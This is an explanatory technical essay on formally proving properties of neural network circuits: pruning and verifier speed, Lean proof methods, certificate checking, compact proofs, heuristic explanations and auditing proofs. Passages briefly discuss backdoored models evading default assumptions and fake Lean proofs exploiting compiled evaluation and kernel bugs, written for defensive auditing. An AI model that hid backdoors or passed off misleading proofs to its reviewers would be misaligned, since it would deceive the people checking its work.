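In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) found that weight sparsity greatly sped up the verification of networks that classify a power grid's operating state as safe or unsafe. For a small grid, they deleted 80 per cent of the weights in a dense network of 150 ReLUs and retrained it, which lowered accuracy from 98.3 to 97.8 per cent. The average time to find how far an input could move before the classification changed fell from 5.5 to 0.3 seconds, and the time to check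 one harder property fell from 473 to 2.1 seconds. For a larger grid, the solver had not finished the dense network after 50 minutes but finished the sparse one in 22 seconds.

They credit the speedup to fewer yes-or-no variables. But retraining also changed the remaining weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the zeros. Solver times can also be erratic. Giving the solver tighter bounds for the dense network should have shortened the proof, but it took 818 seconds instead of 473.

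### Removing neurons or removing weights

Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero, while neuron pruning removes whole neurons with all their connections. Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, compared the two on classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They gave three verifiers, Marabou, MIPVerify and ERAN, ten minutes for each problem. These are the results for their smaller digit network at the heaviest pruning:

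| Network | Hidden neurons | Weights | Accuracy | Marabou, solved of 19 | MIPVerify, solved of 20 | ERAN, solved of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 112 | 52,896 | 98.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% of weights removed | 112 | 5,290 | 98.2% | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| 75% of neurons removed | 27 | 9,624 | 95.1% | 18 | 16 | 20 |

The neuron-pruned network was easier to verify even though it had almost twice as many weights as the weight-pruned one. Its 27 ReLUs allow at most 2²⁷ cases, about 134 million, while the weight-pruned network's 112 ReLUs allow up to about 5 × 10³³. The neuron-pruned network was also three percentage points less accurate.

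Milder weight pruning helped the verifiers little. With 70 per cent of the weights removed, Marabou and MIPVerify solved no problems and ERAN solved 7. On a digit network with twice as many hidden neurons, even removing 90 per cent of the weights helped only Marabou. Guidotti and colleagues conclude that weight pruning works only for small networks and high pruning rates.

They also ran a version of ERAN that only calculates bounds and never searches. It took 2.12 seconds on the original small network, 0.40 seconds on the neuron-pruned version and 0.23 seconds on the weight-pruned version. Without a search, the number of weights largely determines the time, so weight pruning reduced it more.

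The heavily pruned networks also caused numerical failures. MIPVerify sometimes returned "not a number", which its developers traced to the solver's numerical problems with some sparse matrices. Marabou sometimes stopped at once and reported that its constraints could not be satisfied, which would ordinarily mean that no counterexample exists. The researchers suspected a numerical error and counted these runs as unsolved, but anyone who trusted Marabou's output could have accepted them as proofs.

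### Newer tests

More recent work confirms that pruning can shorten the search, but not that removing neurons is generally better. Lastruccio and colleagues tested more than 1,000 ReLU networks with a commercial and an open-source solver. Pruning made the solvers 10 to 10,000 times faster, with larger gains for more complex networks. They attribute this to smaller problems, fewer yes-or-no variables and tighter bounds. The effect on bounds builds up from layer to layer, so deep, narrow networks gained most.

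Weight pruning and a training penalty that encourages whole neurons to disappear both gave many of the best combinations of accuracy and speed in these tests. The penalty also made the largest networks manageable with the least pruning. The tasks differed from those behind the 2020 results, which may explain why the findings seem to conflict. Lastruccio and colleagues searched for inputs that optimise a network's output instead of proving that small changes to an input can't alter its classification.

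Pruning a given percentage of neurons doesn't remove the same number of weights as pruning that percentage of weights. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of five neurons and one output has 40 weights. Removing 20 per cent of the weights leaves 32, while removing 20 per cent of the hidden neurons leaves 28. Very heavy weight pruning can also effectively remove neurons by leaving them with no inputs.

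In a newer test of ReLU stability, *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained networks so that each neuron tends to stay on or off when the image changes slightly. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 1,000 digit images, with a limit of two minutes each. In their largest digit network, with 1.9 million parameters, 69 per cent of the neurons were stable when pixels could change by up to 0.2, and the verifier proved 46 per cent of the images robust. For the best of the three older training methods they tested, the figures were 17 and 2 per cent.

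One of those older methods, the stability penalty from 2018, left only 4 per cent of this network's neurons stable when used alone. Combined with the new method, it let the verifier prove 88.5 per cent of the images robust. But when pixels could change by up to 0.3, the verifier proved no images robust within the limit, even though the new method kept 52.5 per cent of the neurons stable. In a network this large, the remaining unstable neurons can still be far too many to split on.

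The results from Liu, Zhao and colleagues support the view that undecided ReLUs affect verification time. They don't show whether weight pruning or neuron pruning works better in a current verifier, because the study didn't compare the two.

### A fast proof about the wrong network

In the toy quote circuit, deleting the 3/4 and the 1/2 makes the output zero for every input. No ReLU is undecided, and a verifier can immediately prove that the decision is the same for every input. But the circuit then classifies every string as double-quoted, so it gets every single-quoted string wrong.

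Trained networks can lose accuracy in a similar way. On colour photographs with pixel changes of up to 8/255, the stability penalty of Xiao and colleagues cut the average number of undecided ReLUs from 666 to 54. The verifier could then prove about 20 per cent of the images robust, up from 7 per cent, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 50.7 to 40.5 per cent.

In *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025) searched a pruned network for inputs that changed its answer, then ran each one on the original network to check whether it was a real counterexample. When they removed 90 per cent of the weights without retraining, this was faster than searching the original directly on 92.5 per cent of 160 problems with digit and clothing classifiers. Some pruned networks classified little better than random guessing, but they were still useful for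 finding counterexamples because the original network checked every one. If the search finds no counterexample, that does not prove the original has none.

Turning a proof about the pruned network into one about the original requires a bound on the difference between their outputs. If every logit differs by at most δ throughout the region, a margin of m in the pruned network guarantees a margin of at least m − 2δ in the original. Deleting only small weights doesn't guarantee a small δ, because many small changes can add up. A tight bound may require reasoning about the original network's undecided ReLUs, which pruning was meant to avoid.

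An old proof does not necessarily help verify the pruned network either. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of the original network's proof to verify compressed versions. This worked well when compression only rounded the weights. Pruning changed more of the neurons' on/off patterns, so fewer parts of the old proof still applied and the search took longer.

### What a proof assistant could gain

If a solver's search ends without a counterexample, a complete certificate has to cover every case the solver considered. Settling ReLUs in advance leaves fewer cases, which may make the certificate smaller, but the proof must still establish the bounds that settled them. With range arithmetic, each bound takes about one multiplication per nonzero weight, so weight sparsity reduces this work even when the number of cases stays the same.

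The speedups above were measured in external solvers and verifiers, not in a proof assistant's kernel. A solver can also become faster without producing a smaller certificate, for example by solving the same cases more quickly. A direct test would verify the same property before and after pruning, and record the number of cases, the certificate size and the kernel's checking time.

Selecting a circuit removes whole neurons, so it can reduce the number of cases more than weight sparsity alone. A neuron frozen at its average is a constant and never needs splitting. The quote circuit of Gao and colleagues has two MLP neurons, which could produce at most four cases if they were ReLUs, however wide the range of inputs. Somani's three-edge circuit includes an entire MLP with 3,072 LeakyReLUs, any of which could need splitting over a continuous range of inputs.

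## Choosing a method of proof

To prove a claim about a circuit in Lean, an author can have Lean compute the answer for every input if the domain is small enough. Otherwise, the author can calculate bounds that hold for a whole range of inputs, check a certificate from an external verifier, or use an explanation of how the circuit works to rule out most cases. These methods differ in how much computation they need, which domains they can cover, and what software a reader has to trust.

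### Running every input

The toy quote circuit has only eight inputs, so Lean can try them all. Using the integer version of the circuit, with `bit` now returning an integer, the proof is a single command:

```lean
theorem closes_quotes :
    ∀ s d a b : Bool, s ≠ d →
      (0 < out16 ![bit s, bit d, bit a, bit b] ↔ s = true) := by
  decide +kernel
```

The `decide` tactic looks for a decision procedure, a program that works out whether a statement is true. Here the program tries every combination of values for s, d, a and b. The kernel evaluates this program step by step from the definitions and accepts the theorem if the result is "true". Without `+kernel`, Lean would evaluate the program once before the kernel did so again. Either way, the kernel does the whole calculation itself, so the trusted base doesn't grow.

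The `native_decide` tactic compiles the decision procedure to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer. This is much faster than running the procedure in the kernel, but Lean has to record the answer as an extra axiom because the kernel hasn't checked it. Some Lean definitions have hand-written replacements that only compiled programs use. If a replacement computes something different from the definition, `native_decide` can prove a false statement.

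Rocq offers a similar choice, but neither of its fast commands adds an axiom, so readers have to search a proof for these commands to know whether it depends on them.

| Command | How it evaluates | What it adds to the trusted base |
|---|---|---|
| Lean: `decide` | The kernel unfolds definitions | Nothing |
| Lean: `native_decide` | Compiled machine code | Lean's compiler and runtime, the C compiler, and any hand-written replacements |
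| Rocq: `vm_compute` | Bytecode on a virtual machine inside the kernel | The bytecode translator and the virtual machine |
| Rocq: `native_compute` | Machine code, by way of the OCaml language | The translation to OCaml and the OCaml compiler |

Weight sparsity can determine whether a proof is practical to check in the kernel or requires the reader to trust a compiler. Somani's GPT-2-sized circuit takes about 2.4 million multiplications per prompt, or about 3 billion for 1,280 prompts. At 100,000 multiplications a second, a rate chosen only for illustration, a kernel would need about eight and a half hours. A circuit of the same shape with 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero would take about 30 seconds.

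Neither kind of evaluation can cover a continuous range of inputs or every text of ordinary length.

### Bounds for a whole range of inputs

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range. Suppose input j can move by at most rⱼ either way from its central value. Then the sum Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ can move by at most

Σⱼ |wⱼ| · rⱼ

Zero weights add nothing to this total, so weight sparsity tends to keep the ranges narrow, much as it limits rounding error. The weights that remain after sparse training may be larger, which would offset part of the gain.

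Here is a small layer with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1:

p = ReLU(x + y)

q = ReLU(x − y)

output = p − q

Interval arithmetic puts p between 0 and 2 and q between 0 and 1, and therefore the output between −1 and 2. But the output is never negative, because it equals 2y when x is at least y and x + y otherwise. The bound of −1 comes from combining p = 0, which needs x = 0, with q = 1, which needs x = 1.

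Linear bounds avoid some of this by keeping formulas in x and y instead of bare ranges. Since x + y is never negative, p is exactly x + y. The ReLU in q is undecided, because x − y can have either sign. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, so q is at most (x − y + 1)/2. That gives

output ≥ x + y − (x − y + 1)/2 = x/2 + 3y/2 − 1/2 ≥ −1/2

This proves that the output is above −3/4, which the interval bound could not do. Proving that the output is never negative requires splitting q into its two cases.

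Interval bounds can get much looser with depth. For example, suppose one layer computes a = x + y and b = x − y, and the next computes (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2, with no activation functions. Together they return x and y unchanged. If x and y start between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts a and b between −2 and 2, and then gives both outputs the same bounds. Each further pair doubles the range. After ten pairs it runs from −1,024 to 1,024, although the true range is still −1 to 1.

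Linear bounds work in this example because the formulas for a and b cancel exactly. They lose precision only at nonlinear operations, such as undecided ReLUs, but each loss widens the ranges in later layers and can leave more ReLUs undecided there.

A proof assistant suits this method because the rules are the same for every network, so each operation's rule has to be proved sound only once. A rule is sound if the range it calculates always contains the true result. In TorchLean, George and colleagues extend this proof to a whole network by induction over its operations. Each circuit then needs only one calculation with its weights, which the kernel or compiled code can run.

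### Checking an external verifier's bounds

The strongest verifiers adjust their linear bounds and split cases to search for a proof. A checker needs only the bounds they end up with. An undecided ReLU lies above the line αz for any α between 0 and 1. On the same x and y as before, choosing α = 0 for ReLU(x − y) − x/2 gives a lower bound of −1/2, and α = 1 gives −1. Both bounds are true, but the first is tighter. An external program can therefore pick α by any method, because a bad choice can loosen the bound but cannot make it false.

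TorchLean implements its own interval and linear bound calculations in Lean. The interval rules are proved sound. The linear ones have proofs where available, according to TorchLean's summary of what must be trusted in each part. The search that makes α,β-CROWN strong isn't in Lean yet. George and colleagues describe moving it there as ongoing work, and for now they import its results as a certificate.

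That certificate contains four things: a range for the input of each ReLU, linear bounds for each operation, the chosen values of α, and optionally a record of which undecided ReLUs the verifier assumed to be on or off. The Lean checker goes through the network in order, repeats the step for each operation and rejects the certificate if a bound doesn't match. It also checks shapes, the order of operations and the final property. The theorem they are aiming for has the form

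checkCert(G, Φ, C) = true ⇒ Φ(⟦G⟧)

where G is the network, C is the certificate and Φ is the property that the function computed by G should have. If a certificate assumes that some ReLU is on, a complete proof also needs one for the inputs that switch it off.

Exponentials and other transcendental functions are an exception to this checking. For these, TorchLean can call an external library, Arb/FLINT, to compute a range guaranteed to contain the true value. Lean doesn't recheck that guarantee, so the library becomes part of the trusted base.

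On 30 robustness problems with classifiers for handwritten digits, better bounds mattered a good deal:

| Where the bounds came from | Problems proved, of 30 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Lean, intervals | 0 | 6.05 s |
| Lean, linear bounds | 6 | 22.60 s |
| Lean, linear bounds with adjusted α | 6 | 14.21 s |
| External α-CROWN, ordinary processor | 13 | 8.39 s |
| External α-CROWN, graphics chip | 13 | 7.67 s |

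George and colleagues label the checked rows "Lean-verified". The Lean program that produced them used ordinary runtime floats, so the rows are checked results, not theorems the kernel accepted. External results count as TorchLean claims only after the Lean checker replays them.

Another test used a linear digit classifier with 64 inputs and 10 outputs. It classified 349 of 360 images correctly, and the checker confirmed that 318 of those stayed correct when every input could change by up to 0.02. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average. A linear classifier has no ReLUs to split, so this test provides little evidence about deeper networks.

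### Using an explanation of the mechanism

Bound calculations and verifiers require no knowledge of how the circuit works. Gross and colleagues asked whether knowing the mechanism makes proofs shorter. Their transformers read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest, a task called Max-of-K, here with K = 4. Each model has one attention head, a width of 32, and no MLP, biases or normalisation. They trained 151 models from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5 per cent of the 16,777,216 possible.

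All 151 models work in the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to into the output. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only around 0.01 per cent of sequences contain nothing larger. A direct path from the last number to the output has almost no effect.

Each proof has two parts, a program C and a theorem Q. C takes a model's weights and returns a number. Q is the theorem that, for any weights, this number is at most the model's average accuracy. Running C on a model therefore gives a lower bound on its average accuracy. Q is short and the same for all 151 models, so the length of a proof is essentially the length of the run of C, which Gross and colleagues estimate by counting arithmetic operations.

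The simplest C runs the model on every sequence and returns its exact accuracy. Using it requires no understanding of how the model works. For sequences of four numbers, this takes about a minute, according to Gross in *40*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research (Filan, 2025). For 20 numbers, it would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much compute as training GPT-3.

A much shorter proof uses the way softmax combines tokens. Ignore the order of the numbers for a moment, and fix the last one. The lead of a wrong answer over the right one is an average over the tokens, weighted by attention. Multiplying that average by the denominator of the softmax, which is always positive, turns it into a sum with one term for each token:

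c(t₁) + c(t₂) + c(t₃) + c(t₄)

The model is right if this sum is negative for every wrong answer. Take the sequence 50, 12, 37, 20. Suppose the model is right on 50, 12, 12, 20 and also on 50, 37, 37, 20. Then both of these sums are negative:

c(50) + 2c(12) + c(20)

c(50) + 2c(37) + c(20)

The sum for the original sequence is the average of these sums, so it is negative too, and the model must be right on that sequence. C therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The order of the numbers has a small effect, so the program assumes the worst order each time. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

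Shorter proofs have to avoid treating three numbers at once. They bound parts of the calculation separately, using the worst case for each, which can make the overall bound much weaker than necessary. Suppose one part contributes 0 when y is 1 and 10 when y is 2, while another contributes 9 or 11 when y is 1 and −1 or 1 when y is 2. The total is never below 9, but adding the separate minimums, 0 and −1, gives a bound of −1. Moving the second part's average for each y into the first part makes the first part 10 in both cases and leaves a remainder of at least −1, so the bound becomes 9. This rearrangement alone raised the average bound of one group of proofs from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

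The 102 strategies consist of running every sequence, the cubic proof, and 100 variations on the shorter kind of proof. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | Nothing about the mechanism | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Separate paths; order hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | Also that larger numbers get more attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
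| Low-rank attention | Also that one pattern dominates the attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Quadratic attention | The same, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The cubic proof does about 4 million times less arithmetic than running every sequence. Its bound leaves about 787,000 sequences unaccounted for, while the models get about 13,000 wrong on average. The proof also scales well, giving an average bound of 88.4 per cent in under two minutes for sequences of 20 numbers.

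Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of similar length, though, the bound tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest using proofs to grade explanations, since a good explanation should allow a short proof with a tight bound.

### What a proof assistant checked

The paper calls these proofs formal and computer-assisted but does not report checking them in a proof assistant. It includes proofs only of Q and no record of running C. In the interview with Filan, Gross, a Rocq developer, said that the team wrote C in PyTorch and that Q was "currently on pen and paper", but that both could be done in a proof assistant. The code for the cubic proof in slides by Gibson, Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs*, is also in PyTorch, with the conditions that Q relies on written as comments.

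There is also a gap between the two parts, because Q is about real numbers and C runs in floating point. Gross and colleagues state the two error bounds that would close this gap but leave proving them to future work.

In a Lean version, C would be a Lean function and Q an ordinary theorem about it, much like the theorem about TorchLean's checker. Lean's kernel or compiled code would run C on the exported weights. The cubic proof needs about 34 million operations. Some of these are exponentials, which Lean would have to replace with provable bounds. Proof length would also need a different measure, because a Lean proof as short as `decide` can trigger hours of computation. For systems of this kind, Gross and colleagues count the work of checking a proof instead of its length on the page.

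### Compounding errors and low rank

The models' attention scores form a 64 × 64 matrix, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it could attend to. Hardly any of the 4,096 entries are zero, so sparse storage would not help. But the matrix has another kind of structure, in that its rows are nearly identical. The head gives larger numbers higher scores, by about the same amount whatever the last number is.

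A matrix whose rows are all multiples of a single row has rank one. Here is a small example with no zeros:

```
2   4   6
3   6   9
5  10  15
```

In a 3 × 3 matrix whose rows are 2, 3 and 5 times (1, 2, 3), every row is a multiple of the same vector, so the matrix has rank one. Multiplying a 3 × 3 matrix by a vector normally takes nine multiplications, but this one needs only six: three to multiply the vector's entries by 1, 2 and 3, and three to scale the sum of those products by 2, 3 and 5. For a 768 × 768 rank-one matrix, the same method reduces the number of multiplications from 589,824 to 1,536. A dense matrix can therefore take little computation to reason about. A very sparse matrix can also have the highest possible rank, as does the matrix that copies its input unchanged.

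Real weights are only approximately rank one. In the attention matrix, the dominant pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so a proof still has to bound the remainder. At this size, the low-rank proof took 2²² operations and saved no arithmetic. Its advantage grows with the ratio of vocabulary size to model width, which is only two in these models and about 65 in GPT-2.

Bounding the leftover approximation errors is hard. The attention matrix is a product of several smaller matrices, and one can approximate each of them by a rank-one matrix with a small error. These errors mostly cancel when the matrices are multiplied, but a proof that doesn't multiply the matrices out has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. For one such product, Gibson and colleagues report that the largest difference between two entries in the same row is about 1.8. A crude bound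 from the largest entry gives 2.0, but building the bound up one matrix at a time gives 97. An error term that large makes the accuracy bound trivial.

The same thing happens in any long sum. If 1,000 terms are each chosen at random between −0.01 and 0.01, their total will usually be within a few tenths of zero, but it could be as large as 10. To rule out 10, a proof must show that the terms can't all be near 0.01 at once, and in a trained network there may be no short way to show this. Gross and colleagues name this as the main obstacle to compact proofs. Weight sparsity removes part of the obstacle, because a zero weight contributes no error. For larger circuits, this may matter more than the multiplications that sparsity saves.

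Gross described other remedies to Filan. One is to train the network a little more, so that the parts that do nothing useful shrink towards zero. Another uses a crosscoder, a separate network trained to describe a model's activations across all its layers using only a few active features at a time. The certificate would list the active features for each input. A checker would confirm that these features closely reproduce the input, then bound how far the small mismatch could change the output. Checking each input separately would save almost no work, so the plan depends on features combining nearly linearly, which would let the checker treat each feature separately.

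### Estimates instead of worst cases

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) helped fund the Max-of-K work but thinks proofs are the wrong goal for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard. A proof must account for every way parts of a network could interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds a worst-case error, which loosens the bound.

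Proving that there is no hidden pattern can also be extremely hard. Nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π, though nearly everyone expects it. They expect it because they treat the digits as random until someone finds a pattern. ARC wants to reason about networks in the same way. In a heuristic explanation, researchers list the structure they have found, assume there is no other, and make a best estimate. For the Max-of-K model, an explanation based loosely on the cubic proof gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

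ARC grades such explanations by counting bits of surprise. Its example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE in all 256 cases. With no explanation, each case is a coin flip that happened to come out TRUE, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR costs 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so the total falls to

1 + 256 · log₂(4/3) ≈ 107 bits

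One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other half. Describing that pattern takes 23 bits and leaves nothing unexplained, because "A or not A" is always true. In this example, the best explanation is also a proof. For functions like cryptographic hashes, ARC expects that no explanation will do better than treating the output as random.

The main objection is that new structure can overturn an estimate, whereas a theorem remains true whatever is discovered later, as long as its trusted base is sound. ARC accepts that its explanations are open to revision and hopes to make them reliable by searching thoroughly for structure. The objection matters most when someone may have hidden a backdoor, a rare input that triggers bad behaviour, because the default assumption leaves out this kind of structure. Partly for this reason, ARC expects to have to build its explanations while the model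 trains.

A proof assistant could check the arithmetic in an estimate. It could also prove a conditional theorem, such as "if these errors are independent, the accuracy is about 99.9 per cent", but the result would still depend on the assumption. ARC calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable in the long term, whereas Gross told Filan that he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to scaling them. Ordinary proof is clearly practical for a circuit with nine edges, so the disagreement is about networks much larger than those most of this work has tried to verify.

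### What AI provers can write

Every method requires someone to prove the general theorems, such as Q or the soundness of a bound. AI systems can now write some of these proofs. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes using two such systems, Aristotle and Aleph, to verify cryptographic code translated from Rust into Lean. As with tactics, the kernel checks the result, so a mistake by the AI can't make a false theorem pass.

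In February 2026, Aleph proved two previously unproved theorems in the project. Both concern a function that determines how far to shrink a problem in each round of a protocol. The first states that the function's output never exceeds a set maximum, and the second that it never exceeds the distance to the final size. Aleph split the proofs into small reusable lemmas and found that the first proof didn't need one of the available assumptions.

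Klaus and colleagues found the AI provers reliable on case splits, simple arithmetic and routine simplification. People still had to do most of the work on algebraic identities that depend on picking the right library lemmas, and on finding loop invariants, facts that stay true through every step of a repeated calculation. This evidence is thin, consisting of two theorems and some informal experiments, none involving neural networks. Still, much of the routine work on a circuit, such as splitting a ReLU into two cases or doing the short induction that relates sparse and dense products, resembles the tasks that went well.

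People still had to write the right theorem statements. Both theorems that Aleph proved would also hold for a function that always returned zero, so they don't show that the real function does what the protocol needs. A proof that a quote circuit is invariant would have the same weakness. Klaus and colleagues expect the division of labour between people and provers to shift as the provers improve.

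### Matching the method to the circuit

The last column of this table assumes that the proof assistant contains the right definitions and weights.

| Method | Kind of circuit | Kind of domain | What drives the cost | What a reader trusts besides the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation in the kernel | Small or weight-sparse, with exact arithmetic | A short list, or a few binary inputs | Inputs × nonzero weights | Nothing |
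| Compiled evaluation | Dense, with up to millions of weights | A list of hundreds or thousands of prompts | The same, but each step is much faster | The compiler and runtime |
| Interval or linear bounds | Shallow, with few undecided ReLUs | A continuous range where the margin is large | One pass through the nonzero weights | Nothing, if the kernel runs the calculation |
| External verifier with a certificate | Deeper, or with more undecided ReLUs | A continuous range where the margin is small | The number of cases in the certificate | Nothing, if the kernel runs the checker |
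| Explanation of the mechanism | Well understood, with few parts or low-rank matrices | All texts of a given form, or average accuracy over a huge finite set | The cases that the explanation leaves, and the human effort to find it | Nothing, if the proof assistant checks both Q and the run of C |

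## Auditing a finished proof

A proof about a circuit usually comes as a folder containing a checkpoint, an exporter, generated Lean files and a theorem with a name like `closes_quotes`. If Lean accepts the theorem, its statement follows from the definitions in those files. But the definitions may not describe the model people run, and most of the likely mistakes are mismatches between the two.

### From the running model to the kernel

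| Link | What could be wrong | Evidence to ask for | Would the kernel notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The running system uses other weights or prepares its text differently | Hashes of the weights and tokenizer files; software versions | No |
| Exporter | It transposes, drops or rounds weights | The exporter's code; a fresh export that matches | No |
| Circuit | It disagrees with the full model | A faithfulness theorem, or test results labelled as tests | No |
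| Formal definitions | An operation differs from the real one, such as attention without its mask | Comparisons of each layer's output on fresh inputs | Only type errors, such as mismatched shapes |
| Statement | No input meets the hypotheses, or they exclude too many | The full statement; an input that meets every hypothesis | No |
| Proof | A step is missing, or an axiom replaces it | The list of axioms | It rejects invalid steps but accepts any declared axiom |
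| Kernel | It has a bug | A second, independent checker | No |

The first link is easy to overlook because everything in the folder can be correct while the deployed system does something else. George and colleagues point out that a robustness certificate for the wrong padding convention is still valid, but for a different computation. They also warn that exchange formats such as ONNX have numbered versions of their operations, so what an exported network computes can depend on the software that reads it.

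A proof is easier to audit if its author has sorted the claims by type of evidence. Somani lists separately what he verified, what he only measured and what he doesn't claim. His measured results include perplexity, the full model's accuracy with parts switched off, and the match between exact arithmetic and PyTorch.

### Checking the theorem

Three lines of Lean cover a good part of the audit of the toy circuit:

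```lean
#check @closes_quotes
#print axioms closes_quotes

example : ∃ s d : Bool, s ≠ d := ⟨true, false, by decide⟩
```

The first prints the whole statement, including hypotheses declared elsewhere in the file. The second lists every axiom the proof depends on, directly or through other theorems. The third proves that some input satisfies s ≠ d.

Lean's manual lists three standard axioms as harmless: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If a proof also depends on `sorryAx`, it is unfinished somewhere, because Lean uses that axiom to stand in for `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. The blue double check marks in the editor don't rule this out, since they appear even when the theorem relies on an unfinished lemma. Searching the files for `sorry` is still worthwhile because it also finds unfinished theorems that the main one doesn't use.

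Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fake proof that Lean accepted. For a one-byte slice at an enormous position in a string, Lean's definition gave the empty string, but the compiled code gave the whole string. The proof used both results to derive a contradiction, and from that the theorem. The kernel had no bug here. The axiom list showed a fourth axiom besides the three standard ones, with a name ending in `native_decide.ax_1_1`. The manual gives a different name, `Lean.trustCompiler`, for the axiom behind compiled evaluation, so an auditor should question any axiom outside the standard three instead of searching for one name.

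Two more tools guard against deliberately misleading proofs, and the manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. lean4checker replays the stored proofs through the kernel, which catches theorems that a metaprogram added without a check. comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, replays it and confirms that the theorem matches a statement the auditor wrote separately. Neither can check a proof that uses compiled evaluation, such as `native_decide`, which a dense circuit may need. Weight sparsity therefore has a benefit besides speed, because it can make a circuit small enough for the kernel to evaluate, and comparator can then check the proof.

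### Errors in a published Lean project

An axiom list doesn't show a theorem's hypotheses, and a bad hypothesis can undermine a result as much as a bad axiom. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) reviews Lean proofs about SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. The project doesn't involve neural networks, but its proofs depend on the same kind of chain, including an exporter that turns code into Lean definitions. The announcement claimed proofs for 62 processor instructions, but Gunton counted 51 that were complete and correct.

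One theorem's hypotheses required the same number to be both 0 and 1. Someone had copied a hypothesis from another section, and Lean automatically added it to the theorem 50 lines below. No input could satisfy both conditions, so the theorem was vacuously true and the kernel accepted the proof. Printing the full statement would have shown the two hypotheses side by side.

Other theorems compared instructions that load two or four bytes with the specification for loading one byte. All six theorems about loading depended on `sorry`, and three instructions had no theorem. An AI agent found the contradictory hypotheses and the wrong specifications after a reviewer, Alex Hicks, asked it to list every theorem with its assumptions and judge whether they were reasonable.

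Ordinary testing found the remaining fault. For one jump instruction, the specification adds two numbers and clears the lowest bit of the sum. If the sum is 1,001, the program should jump to 1,000. SP1 left out the second step, and its prover crashed when the sum was odd. The theorem assumed that the sum was divisible by 4, so it was true but didn't cover odd sums. A circuit theorem can miss a fault in the same way if its domain leaves out the prompts that the circuit gets wrong.

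*Latency-Preserving Rewrites and Translation Validation for Dynamic Quantum Circuits* (2026), a Lean project about programs for quantum computers, shows how to prevent some of this. The researchers wrote the statement of each main theorem by hand and committed it before any proof existed. A script checks that nobody has since weakened a statement to make its proof work. The project also includes a counterexample for every side condition, showing that the theorem fails without that condition.

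The toy circuit's theorem would fail that last test. The output is 3/4 − 5/8 = 1/8 when s and d are both 1, and 0 when both are 0. So for all 16 inputs, the output is positive exactly when s = 1, and the author could prove a stronger theorem by dropping the condition s ≠ d.

### Checking the export

Hashes tie a proof to particular files. For the toy circuit, the auditor needs hashes of both the checkpoint and the separate record of removed connections, because without that record the circuit would again include the deleted weight of 0.31. The versions of the exporter, Lean and its libraries should be recorded too. Gunton found that the SP1 project gave its Lean version but not the version of SP1 it had exported.

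A matching hash shows only that two files are identical. Running the exporter again and comparing the result with the Lean files would expose manual edits made after the export, but a faulty exporter would repeat its mistake. The auditor therefore also has to run the original model and the formal definitions on fresh inputs and compare the outputs of each layer, allowing for floating-point rounding.

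Another useful test is to change a weight and rebuild the proof. In the toy circuit's first matrix, changing 3/4 to −3/4 makes the output 0 for single quotes, so `closes_quotes` becomes false and its proof should fail. Changing 3/4 to 1/2 doesn't alter the decision on any input the theorem covers (those with s ≠ d), so the proof should still pass. But the same change should break the proof of a robustness theorem that allows each coordinate of the final vector to move by 1/4, because the radius for single quotes drops from 1/3 to 2/9. Zeros need testing too, because replacing the one in row 1, column 3 with −1 makes the circuit wrong when s and a are both 1.

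If a proof still passes after a change that makes its claim false, the theorem may refer to another copy of the weights, or its hypotheses may contradict each other. If the proof fails after the change, that is weaker evidence that the original was sound, because some tactic scripts break whenever any number changes.

### Kernel bugs in 2026

On 25 July 2026, someone published a supposed Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda accepted it, according to a notice on the security site Openwall (2026). The proof relied on a kernel bug that could also make comparator accept an invalid proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that nanoda didn't have this bug but had an unrelated one, and that a single proof could exploit both. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, said in a comment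 on the exploit, quoted in the Openwall notice, that this "is going to keep happening."

A different bug, fixed six days earlier, was less serious. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), it required a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, and it did not affect comparator. A program that imports weights while Lean compiles is a metaprogram that runs in that process, so an auditor who doesn't trust the program's author should use comparator.

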